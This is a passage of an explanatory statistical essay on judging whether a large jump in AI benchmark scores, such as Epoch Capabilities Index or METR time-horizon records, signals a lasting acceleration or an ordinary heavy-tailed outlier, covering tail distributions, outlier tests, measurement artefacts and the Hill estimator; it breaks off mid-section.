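# Telling a regime change in AI capability from a heavy-tailed outlier

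## What has to be told apart

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that each new model attempts. The frontier is the best score any model has reached by a given date. It often follows a fairly steady line, which forecasters extend to estimate what models will be able to do in a year or two. Occasionally a model scores far above this line, and forecasters have to decide whether to change their forecasts.

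The question came up in April 2026 with Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview. In the accompanying technical document, Anthropic calculated that its systems' capability had recently been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one splits the record, and said it did not know whether later models would continue the trend.

A jump is a new frontier model's gain over the previous best score. Jumps come from a generating process, the mechanism that produces the observations, which statisticians describe with a probability distribution and a trend. A regime change is a lasting change in that process, so later observations also come from the changed process. A large jump may be the start of a regime change, or it may be one of three other things.

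### Four explanations for one large jump

Suppose the frontier has been rising by one point a month, the trend line stands at 100 today, and a new model scores 106.

The extra six points may be an artefact of measurement. Perhaps the developer tuned the model to these particular tests, or perhaps too few of the problems are hard enough to place such a strong model precisely. Fresh tests would then shrink the gap, and the next model would land on the old line. (One kind of artefact lasts longer: if the scale itself stretches near the top, later models will look too good as well.)

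The points may also be real but come from an unchanged process. Some processes produce mostly small gains and a few very large ones, and a forecaster who has seen only the small ones will mistake a large one for a regime change. In that case the trend needs no revision, though the margins of error around it probably do.

A one-off is a real gain with an unusual cause. For example, a developer might find a training method that works once, or spend several times the usual amount on a single model. Progress then continues at its old rate.

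Only a regime change justifies a steeper forecast. If AI systems had begun to speed up the research that produces their successors, each new model would be further above the old line than the one before it. In the table, the new rate is two points a month.

| Explanation | Next model, two months later | Best model after a year | More jumps of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement artefact | 102 | 112 | None, once the tests are sound |
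| Ordinary large draw | 102 to 108 | 112 to 118 | As often as before |
| One-off with its own cause | 102 to 108 | 112 to 118 | Only if the cause returns |
| Regime change | 110 | 130 | As the new process dictates |

The ranges depend on whether the gain carries over to later models. If each model builds on the last, the six-point gain lasts and the line continues from 106 at its old slope. Statisticians call this a level shift. If models instead scatter around an underlying trend, the next one tends to fall back towards that trend.

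A level shift therefore puts the next model at 108, and a doubled rate puts it at 110. Two points is within the ordinary scatter of most such series, so one more model will rarely be enough to tell these explanations apart. After a year, their predictions differ by twelve points. The ordinary draw and the one-off predict the same scores at least until another large jump arrives, so an analyst needs the history of earlier jumps or some knowledge of the cause to separate them. The explanations can also combine, as when a flaw in the tests makes a real gain look bigger than it is.

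### How large an ordinary jump can get

To judge whether a jump is ordinary, one needs a distribution for the ordinary ones. Three candidates matter most.

Under an exponential distribution, the chance of exceeding x is P(X > x) = e^(−x/m), where m is the mean. Each equal increase in x cuts this chance by the same factor. If the median jump is one point, each additional point halves the chance, so a jump above ten points has a chance of one in 1,024.

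In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. This distribution tends to arise when many independent factors multiply, and it yields large values more often than an exponential distribution does.

The Pareto distribution is the standard model of a heavy tail, a distribution in which very large values are far more common than under a bell curve or an exponential. Its formula is

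P(X > x) = (u/x)^α, for x at or above u,

where u is the smallest size to which the rule applies and α is the tail index. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. Doubling x multiplies the chance by 2^(−α) wherever one starts. With α = 1.5 that factor is about 0.35, so of all the jumps above ten points, some 35 percent also exceed twenty. Under the exponential with a median of one point, the corresponding share is one in 1,024.

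Tail indices vary a good deal from field to field. In his survey of such cases, Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, gives about 3 for daily moves of the Dow Jones share index, 1.5 for the revenues of Hollywood's top films, two-thirds for the seismic moment of earthquakes (roughly their energy) and 0.4 for the intensity of wars. These differences have consequences for quite basic statistics. At a tail index of 2 or less the variance is infinite, and at 1 or less so is the mean. A finite sample still has an average, of course. But as Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, explains, with an infinite mean that average is no reliable guide to what the next sample will look like. (Newman's exponent describes the density of the distribution and is larger than the tail index by one.)

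If X is Pareto, the logarithm of X/u is exponential with mean 1/α, so a test designed for exponential data also works on the logarithms of Pareto data. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, rely on this link and on a theorem that the upper tails of many distributions come to resemble either an exponential or a Pareto. Under this theorem, the lognormal's tail comes to resemble an exponential, although the resemblance may appear only very far out.

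What matters most for judging a record jump is how the largest value grows as observations accumulate. Newman gives a quick argument. In n draws one expects about one value beyond the point that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. Setting (u/x)^α equal to 1/n and solving for x gives

x = u · n^(1/α).

For α above 1, the expected maximum of n draws is exactly n · u · B(n, 1 − 1/α), where B is the beta function, and for large n it grows in proportion to n^(1/α). Going from ten draws to thirty roughly doubles the expected maximum when α = 1.5 and raises it by 44 percent when α = 3. With an exponential distribution, each tripling of the sample adds a fixed amount instead.

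The figures below are the jump sizes that one draw in n exceeds for three processes, each with a median jump of one point. The lognormal's logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, and the Pareto has a tail index of 1.5.

| Process | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.3 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| Lognormal | 3.6 | 6.3 | 10.2 | 22.0 |
| Pareto | 2.9 | 6.1 | 13.6 | 63.0 |

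In the bottom row, the largest jump grows from about three points to sixty-three even though the process doesn't change. Anyone who watches a heavy-tailed process for long enough should expect a new maximum, sometimes far above the old one.

The left-hand columns show that with ten to thirty observations, about as many as a series of frontier models offers, the typical largest jump is much the same size under all three processes. We can therefore seldom tell from the data which process is at work, even though their rare jumps differ much more in size. Among histories of thirty jumps, one in ten will contain a jump above about 8 points if the process is exponential, and above about 27 points if it is this Pareto.

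### P-values, false alarms and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that all the jumps, including the largest, come from one unchanged distribution. The analyst picks a test statistic, a number that measures how far the data depart from what the null hypothesis predicts. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the model's other assumptions are true. If the p-value falls below a cut-off fixed in advance, often 0.05 or 0.1, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis.

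Suppose thirty jumps have a median of one point and the largest is 12 points. If the test statistic is the size of the largest jump, the p-value is 1 − (1 − P(X > 12))^30. Under the exponential distribution in the table, this is 0.007, which most people would call strong evidence of something unusual. Under the lognormal it is 0.18, and under the Pareto 0.30. The conclusion therefore depends on a choice of distribution that thirty observations can hardly justify.

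*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a p-value tests a whole set of assumptions together, so a small one does not show which assumption failed. It might be the hypothesis under test, the assumed shape of the tail, or the assumption that nobody chose to run the test because the jump looked striking. The p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A value of 0.007 does not mean there is a 0.7 percent chance that the jump was ordinary, because the calculation assumes that it was.

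A false alarm is a rejection of a null hypothesis that is true. With a cut-off of 0.1, false alarms should occur in one case out of ten, but only if the assumed distribution is right. Wheatley and Sornette drew samples of thirty from a distribution with a tail somewhat fatter than the exponential's, planted no outliers, and tested for three outliers as if the data were exponential. For one such tail, a powerful check of the exponential assumption failed to reject it about half the time. An analyst reassured by that check would have raised false alarms in 30 to 50 percent of cases.

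Riva, Neuman and Guadagnini (2013), in *On the identification of Dragon Kings among extreme-valued outliers*, ran a similar exercise on twelve artificial signals, each generated by a single heavy-tailed process. In all twelve, some points fell outside the bands meant to contain ordinary values. A few such points are unsurprising in samples this large, but an analyst with real data would not have known that they came from the same process as the rest.

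Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect. In other simulations, Wheatley and Sornette planted one outlier among exponential draws with a mean of 1 and tested for it with a cut-off of 0.1. When the outlier was about 4 and the sample had fifteen values, their preferred test found it 30 percent of the time. With an outlier of about 7 among thirty values, it did so 72 percent of the time. That fell to 64 percent when the sample grew to fifty, because the largest ordinary draw tends to be higher in a bigger sample, which makes the outlier stand out less. With power as low as 30 percent, failing to find an outlier in a short series is very weak evidence that there is none.

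### Outliers, dragon-kings and regime changes

All of this concerns whether one event fits the distribution of the others, which is what an outlier test checks. A forecaster instead wants to know whether future events will follow a new process. The two questions are easy to confuse, and the term "dragon-king", used in the literature on extreme events, makes them even easier to confuse.

Laherrère and Sornette (1998), in *Stretched exponential distributions in Nature and Economy*, ranked French urban areas by population and found that, on a suitable scale, all of them fell along a straight line except Paris, which was far above it. They called this the king effect, and found China and India in the same position among the world's countries. Sornette and Anders Johansen then found market crashes that seemed too large for the distribution of other losses, and called them outliers. According to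 Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, Sornette and Johansen later dropped that word because to a statistician it suggests bad data that should be discarded, whereas these events were important parts of the story. Sornette settled on "dragon-king" in a 2009 paper, with "king" referring to extreme size and "dragon" to an origin unlike that of the other events.

A dragon-king is an event that is too large to fit the distribution of the other events and has a distinct mechanism behind it. The idea is a reply to an older view, which Sornette associates with the physicist Per Bak, that a great earthquake is just a small one that did not stop. If that view is right, extreme events differ from the others only in size, and there is no separate cause to look for. Deciding between the two views is hard, partly because the answer can depend on which events the distribution is fitted to. Sornette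 and Ouillon describe a study of catastrophe insurance claims from 1990 to 2004 in which the two largest losses were outliers when the curve was fitted to all the claims, but there were no outliers when it was fitted only to the upper tail.

Even a genuine dragon-king need not start a new regime. Sornette attributes the size of Paris to centuries of centralised government, yet the sizes of other French cities still follow their usual distribution. He describes the mechanisms behind such events as transient and active only at special times. In December 1999, a storm brought 410 millimetres of rain in one day to Maiquetía airport in Venezuela, where the previous record since 1961 was 140. Sornette and Ouillon report an analysis that sorted the rainfall events since 1961 into three types and assigned the storm to one of them, long wet spells with a heavy tail. The storm's mechanism differed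 from that of an ordinary downpour, but it had been part of the local climate all along. Calling such a storm a one-off or a rare draw from an unchanged mixture is partly a matter of taste, and the choice makes little difference to a forecast of next year's rain.

A regime change can begin without an outlier. Sornette notes that many systems switch to qualitatively different behaviour when some underlying condition shifts smoothly, without a large shock. The same can happen in a series of jumps. Suppose that thirty exponentially distributed jumps have a median of one point, and that the median then doubles for the next ten. The largest of those ten will typically be about 6.6 points. An analyst who tests it as the largest of forty draws from the old process gets a p-value of about 0.33 and sees no reason to suspect a change. Yet the ten jumps together add about 29 points to the frontier,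 compared with about 14 under the old process.

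## Turning benchmark scores into a series of jumps

The calculations so far started from a finished list of jumps. In practice, an analyst has to build that list from benchmark scores by choosing a measure of capability, then whose models to include, which of their releases to count, and whether to measure gains per release or per unit of time. These choices affect how unusual the largest jump looks.

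### Choosing a measure

The simplest measure is the percentage of problems a model solves on one benchmark. It is easy to understand and needs no statistical model, but it covers only one kind of task and soon stops being useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Few benchmarks therefore last long enough to supply even ten jumps. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, saturated even faster. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a web page on the OpenAI model released in December 2025, lists 32 percent for that model and 100 percent for the best model less than a year later.

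A second measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The evaluation group METR estimates it by timing people on a set of mostly software tasks, running models on the same tasks and fitting a curve of success against the logarithm of task length. Hours of work are easy to understand, and the scale has no built-in maximum, but METR can only measure horizons for which it has enough long tasks. According to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best model had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026. Estimates well below 16 hours were already imprecise. In Epoch AI's copy of the METR data, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a horizon of 4.8 hours, with a confidence interval from 1.8 to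 20.4 hours.

The third option is to combine many benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does. The ECI is the best public basis for a series of jumps because it covers several years on one scale. However, its scores are estimates from a statistical model, so anyone using them needs to know what that model assumes.

### How the ECI puts models on one scale

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who have answered different questions. Each model has one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score S, as a fraction of full marks, is

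S = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, D, scores 50 percent. The slope, a, reflects how much the problems vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a is large, and a small increase in capability raises scores from near zero to near 100 percent. On a benchmark with D = 2 and a = 2, a model with capability 2 scores 50 percent, one with capability 3 scores 88 percent, and one with capability 4 scores 98 percent.

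Models that took several benchmarks make it possible to place all the models on one scale. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new one took only a hard test, and a third took both. The third model's two results show how far apart the tests are in difficulty, which makes the old and new models comparable even though they share no test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs, and estimated every C, D and a together by least squares. The fit did not use release dates, so the fairly straight line that frontier models follow over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

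The scores alone cannot determine a zero or a unit for this scale. The formula depends only on a(C − D), so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves all predicted scores as they were. So does doubling every C and D while halving every a. Someone has to pick two fixed points, and Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The conversion is

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet).

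In the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81, OpenAI's o1 has 2.28 and GPT-5 has 2.65. These values put o1 at 141.2.

So a model at 150 is not 15 percent more capable than one at 130. Differences can still be compared, because a jump three times as large as another stays three times as large whichever fixed points one picks. That choice therefore doesn't affect tests that compare jumps with each other, but an error in the shape of the curve can distort them. If real scores don't follow this S-shaped formula, some parts of the scale will be stretched relative to others, and jumps in the stretched parts will look too big.

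Old scores also change, because a new model's result on an old benchmark shifts the estimates of that benchmark's difficulty and slope, and therefore the estimated capability of every other model tested on it. Adding new benchmarks has the same effect, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven had just been added to the index.

These shifts can change which models count as record holders. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In the data Epoch AI published in early July, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.29 points, so Claude Fable 5 had set no record. By September, Claude Fable 5 led again, by 0.77 points. Jump sizes also change. OpenAI's o3-pro improved on o3 by 1.99 points in Epoch AI's analysis of data up to December 2025, which included some older models with fewer scores,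 but by only 0.45 points in the September 2026 data. A series of jumps should therefore come from a single version of the index.

### The frontier from March 2023 to September 2026

The scores below come from the data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. Epoch lists two sets of record holders, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Merging the two sets and keeping only models that beat every earlier score leaves 18 frontier models, with 17 jumps between them.

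| Frontier model | Developer | Released | ECI | Jump | Days since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.19 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.51 | 0.32 | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.61 | 1.10 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | 1.19 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.00 | 1.20 | 38 |
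| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 6.64 | 84 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | 104 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 16 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | 42 |
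| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 47 |

The median jump is 1.96 points and the mean is 2.13. The two largest jumps are from o1-mini and o1, the first reasoning models in the table, and together they account for 35 percent of the total rise.

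Many of the smaller jumps are within measurement error. The 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.95 to 164.88, which is wider than every jump except the two largest. Neighbouring models tend to be tested on the same benchmarks, so they probably share some of this error, and their order is somewhat more certain than the intervals suggest. Still, a jump of 0.3 points is weak evidence of a real difference.

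The table omits Claude Mythos Preview because the public data contain no score for it; Anthropic measured that model on its own version of the index. The table also stops at 1 September 2026, although later models have set new records. Globaia puts the frontier at 174 in November 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but that number comes from a later refit that also changed older models' scores. GPT-5.2 rose from 153.31 to 155, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* now lists that model at 152 instead of 149.97. Adding 174 to the table would produce a jump of 11.5 points that mixed real progress with a change of scale and skipped any records in between.

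### Whose models, and which releases

A frontier that includes every developer suits questions about what the best AI can do, but it leaves out much of the progress within each company. In the September data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made Anthropic's largest gain over its own previous best, 7.51 points in February 2025. That is more than any jump in the table, but the model does not appear there because o1 had already scored 0.87 points higher. Claude Fable 5 beat Anthropic's previous best by 4.75 points but exceeded the previous frontier by only 0.77.

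A single company's models share staff, methods and data, so their scores are closer to draws from one generating process than scores on the combined frontier are. The company can also include its unreleased models in the series. But a company catching up with its rivals will show a burst of progress even if the frontier is advancing at its usual rate. The combined frontier can be distorted too. If more companies compete for first place, records will come more often and in smaller steps, even if no company has changed its pace.

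The next choice is which releases to count. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried two rules. One keeps only models that beat all previous scores, as in the table. The other keeps every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not it set a record, and drops minor variants.

Counting only record scores makes every jump positive, as the exponential and Pareto distributions require. It also favours lucky measurements, because a model whose score is too high by chance is more likely to set a record. The error then inflates that model's jump and shrinks the next one. Counting every main release weakens this selection but produces negative jumps, so those distributions no longer apply directly.

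Including or excluding minor variants of a model can change the size of a jump considerably. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computation on each answer. If these were excluded, the record before Claude Fable 5 would be the ordinary GPT-5.5's 158.67 points, and Claude Fable 5's jump would be 3.81 points instead of 0.77. That would make it the third largest jump in the series rather than one of the smallest. Either rule is defensible, which is a good reason to choose one before looking at the jump.

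### Jumps per release or per unit of time

Measuring one jump per release counts each new record as one event, no matter how long it took to arrive. GPT-4 stayed on top for almost a year, while the median stay has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A company that releases one large improvement in three stages turns one big jump into three small ones, and a company that waits combines several small jumps into one big one.

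Dividing each jump by the time since the last record creates new outliers. The fastest advance in the table becomes o3's, at 2.43 points in 16 days, or about 4.6 points a month, and o1-mini's jump falls from first place to fourth. But o3 came so soon after Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly because two companies happened to release models in the same few weeks. If Google had waited a month, o3's rate would have been quite different.

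Using fixed periods avoids very short intervals. Adding up the frontier's gains by calendar quarter gives 13 values from April 2023 to June 2026, the first three of which are zero. The largest is still 6.64 points, but that is 2.3 times the median, compared with 3.4 times when gains are counted by release. A single large gain stands out less because gains from several releases in the same quarter are added together. However, the series is shorter and contains zeros, and the choice of where the quarters begin is arbitrary.

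Another way to account for time is to measure a model's trend surplus, the amount by which it scores above what the earlier trend predicted for its release date. For example, o1 jumped 6.03 points but scored only about 1.6 points above Epoch AI's trend line for record-setting reasoning models, which rises 14 points a year. That line was fitted using models released after o1. In December 2024, it would have had only one earlier point, o1-mini, and a forecaster using the trend of the older models would have found a far larger surplus. For a real forecast, the trend must be fitted only to models released before the one being examined.

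Jumps per release are the natural choice for testing the largest jump against the others, since they at least correspond to actual models. Deciding whether progress has become faster requires accounting for time, so the trend surplus is better for that purpose.

### Minutes and doublings

The scale used to measure a series can determine the result of an outlier test. For example, METR's time horizons up to November 2025 can be measured in minutes or in doublings. Epoch AI's data show twelve increases in the record time horizon from GPT-4 onwards. The three below are the largest in minutes, the largest in doublings, and one more for comparison.

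| Model | Previous record, minutes | New record, minutes | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 8.6 | 18.7 | 10 | 1.13 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 56.1 | 91.3 | 35 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 161.8 | 288.9 | 127 | 0.84 |
| Median of all twelve jumps | | | 13.5 | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the largest gain in minutes, 3.6 times that of the runner-up, o3, but it ranks second in doublings, behind a model that gained only ten minutes.

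The p-values for the same twelve jumps differ just as much between minutes and doublings. If the gains on each scale are exponentially distributed with the median shown in the table, the chance that the largest of twelve is at least 127 minutes is about 0.017, which would look like good evidence of an outlier. The chance that the largest is at least 0.84 doublings is about 0.96.

Part of this difference arises because the logarithm of a Pareto variable is exponential. If gains in doublings are exponential with a median of 0.41, the factor r by which the horizon grows at each gain follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1/0.41, or about 2.4. The same process is therefore heavy-tailed when measured in multiples, even though it is thin-tailed in doublings. The rest of the difference comes from growth in the record itself. A gain in minutes is the previous record times (r − 1), and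 the previous record rose thirtyfold over the series, from 5.4 to 162 minutes, so gains in minutes would have kept growing even if the process had not changed.

Doublings are therefore the better scale for outlier tests here. The tests assume that early and late jumps come from one distribution, which is clearly false when the jumps are measured in minutes. Minutes may still matter to someone who wants to know how much work AI systems can take over, but an extreme jump in minutes is weak evidence that the process has changed.

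The ECI scale is already roughly logarithmic. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched, so o1-mini's 6.64-point jump would multiply the horizon by about 2.5. Taking the logarithm of ECI scores would therefore compress the scale a second time. Taking logarithms of the jumps serves a different purpose, which is to test whether their sizes follow a Pareto distribution. A Pareto tail in ECI points would mean an enormously heavy tail in hours.

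### Jumps that come from the tests

Some jumps come from the way benchmarks are scored. The best-known dispute over this began in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that smaller language models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had. They called these emergent. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that all-or-nothing scoring produced many of the sudden rises.

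A simple example reproduces the effect. Suppose an answer has ten steps and counts as correct only if all of them are right. If each step independently has a chance p of being right, the chance of a correct answer is p^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fully correct answer | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.107 | 0.349 |

The top row rises evenly, while the bottom row stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models by how close each answer was to the right number, and the sudden rises became gradual. In a large collection of tests called BIG-bench, over 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

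Later work supports part of the original claim. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a threshold, even with smooth metrics. How tasks are scored explains many of the sudden rises, but some abilities seem to appear at a threshold.

The same arithmetic affects time horizons, because METR's tasks have many steps. If a model gets each step right 98 percent of the time and cannot recover from an error, it has an even chance of finishing a 34-step task. At 99 percent, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, so one percentage point of reliability doubles the length of task it can complete at those odds. The doubling matters to an employer, since half-finished work may be worth nothing, but it is a poor reason to think that the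 pace of the underlying improvement has changed.

Ceilings cause a different problem. Solving the ECI formula for capability gives

C = D + (1/a) × ln(S/(1 − S)).

Going from 50 to 51 percent on a benchmark implies a capability gain of 0.04/a, while going from 98 to 99 percent implies 0.70/a, almost 18 times as much. Converting a single benchmark this way can therefore produce a large jump from a few lucky answers or a few errors in the answer key. The ECI is less sensitive to these because it fits the scores themselves, and near the ceiling the predicted score hardly changes with capability. Its estimate then depends on the harder benchmarks, of which there may be few.

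Ho and colleagues point out that few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, so most results lie on the flat bottom of the curve and the fit probably overestimates the benchmarks' difficulty. The first model to do well on such a test may therefore be scored too high until others have taken it. The 90 percent interval also widens towards the top of the table, from 3.2 points for o3 to 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. Part of that increase comes from using GPT-5 as a fixed point, since intervals tend to widen with distance from it.

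Finally, tuning to particular benchmarks can inflate ECI scores, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Developers may also publish only their most flattering results. To limit this selective reporting, Epoch runs many tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards. Neither step helps against tuning to a public test, which requires testing models on new problems or ordinary work instead. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

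## Estimating how large ordinary jumps can get

An analyst can estimate the tail index, α, from a list of past jumps, and then use it to estimate the chance of an ordinary jump of any given size. The calculation is short enough to do by hand. But with fewer than thirty jumps, the estimate is very uncertain and can change a lot depending on whether the sample includes the jump in question.

### The Hill estimator

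The standard method is the Hill estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill published in 1975. It has four steps:

1. Put the jumps in order of size.
2. Choose a threshold u above which the Pareto distribution is supposed to hold, and keep the k jumps above it.
3. Divide each of these by u, take the natural logarithm, and average the results.
4. Take the reciprocal of that average.

As a formula,

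α̂ = k / Σ ln(xᵢ/u).

The formula works because the logarithms in step 3 have a mean of 1/α if the jumps are Pareto. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, derive the same formula by maximum likelihood, choosing the α that makes the observed data most probable. Their exponent, like Newman's, is the tail index plus one. They give the standard error as roughly α̂/√k.

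Ten jumps above a threshold of one point might be 1.05, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.5, 3.4 and 10. Their logarithms add up to 6.66, so α̂ is 10/6.66, or 1.5, with a standard error of 0.47.

For so few observations, an interval based on the chi-square distribution is better than the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. If the threshold is known in advance and the Pareto distribution holds above it, 2α times the sum of the logarithms follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, whatever the value of α. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from α̂ · q₁/(2k) to α̂ · q₂/(2k), where q₁ and q₂ are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that distribution. For k = 10, these are 9.59 and 34.17, and the interval for α runs from about 0.7 to 2.6.

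That range is wide in practice. Suppose the analyst wants to know the probability that at least one of the next ten jumps above the threshold will exceed 10 points.

| Tail index | Chance of a jump above 10 points among the next ten |
|---|---|
| 0.72 (lower end) | 88 percent |
| 1.5 (estimate) | 27 percent |
| 2.56 (upper end) | 3 percent |

Such a jump is nearly certain at the lower end, where the distribution has no finite mean, and would be very surprising at the upper end. Halving the standard error takes four times as many jumps. Clauset and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 50 observations for a reliable estimate, but even with 50, the interval around 1.5 would run from 1.1 to 1.9.

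### Where the tail begins

The example assumed a known threshold. In real data the Pareto distribution usually holds only above some size, if it holds at all, and the analyst has to find that size. Setting the threshold too high discards usable data, while setting it too low includes small jumps that follow some other distribution. Including those jumps typically makes the tail look heavier than it is and, as Wheatley and Sornette warn, hides outliers.

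Analysts often choose the threshold with a Hill plot, which graphs the estimate against the threshold. They look for the lowest threshold above which the curve is roughly flat. The plot for the 17 ECI jumps has no convincing flat stretch. With the threshold at the smallest jump, 0.29 points, the estimate is 0.57. It rises to 1.3 at a threshold of 1.10, about 2.1 at 1.96, and 2.3 at 2.33, then falls to 1.4 at 3.16, where only two jumps remain. Some analysts in finance instead use the largest √n or n/10 observations, which here would leave four jumps or two.

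Clauset and colleagues replace the visual judgement with a procedure. For each candidate threshold, they fit α and measure the largest vertical gap between the fitted cumulative distribution and the actual one, then keep the threshold where that gap is smallest. For the ECI jumps, this gives a threshold of about 2 points, which leaves eight jumps to fit, with an α of about 2.2.

They next check whether a Pareto distribution is plausible. They simulate many samples from the fitted distribution, refit each one from scratch, and count how many have a larger gap between sample and fit than the real data. If no more than a tenth do, they reject the Pareto. Finally, they compare the fit with that of rival distributions, especially the lognormal. They calculate the log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the data are more probable under the Pareto and negative if they are more probable under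 the rival. They then test whether the ratio is further from zero than chance would explain.

The procedure suits large samples. In tests on artificial data, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 observations in the tail to locate the threshold well. With 100 observations or fewer, their check typically failed to reject the Pareto even when the data came from an exponential or a lognormal. Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012) note in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions* that the check also sometimes rejects simulated data that do follow a power law.

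Even large samples do not always distinguish a power law from a lognormal. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets that other researchers had supposed to follow power laws, from city populations to solar flares. A power law was plausible for 17 of them, but they could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24. They found the case for a power law truly convincing only for word frequencies in *Moby Dick*.

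A different approach avoids assuming a Pareto tail from the start. The theorem behind Wheatley and Sornette's tests concerns the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a jump exceeds the threshold by more than y, given that it exceeds it at all, is

P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail with a tail index of 1/ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential, and a negative ξ means jumps have a maximum size. For the 13 ECI jumps above one point, the best fit has ξ at about 0.05, which is almost exactly exponential. The standard error is about 0.3, so the rough 95 percent interval runs from −0.5, a distribution with a maximum, to 0.6, a Pareto with a tail index of about 1.6.

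The Hill estimator gives α = 1.24 for the same 13 jumps, which implies a very heavy tail. It assumes a Pareto tail, so the many middling jumps produce a small α. A likelihood comparison slightly favours the exponential over the Pareto, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.43).

### Including or excluding the suspect jump

In the worked example, the largest of the ten jumps was 10 points and the next largest was 3.4. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether the 10-point jump is ordinary.

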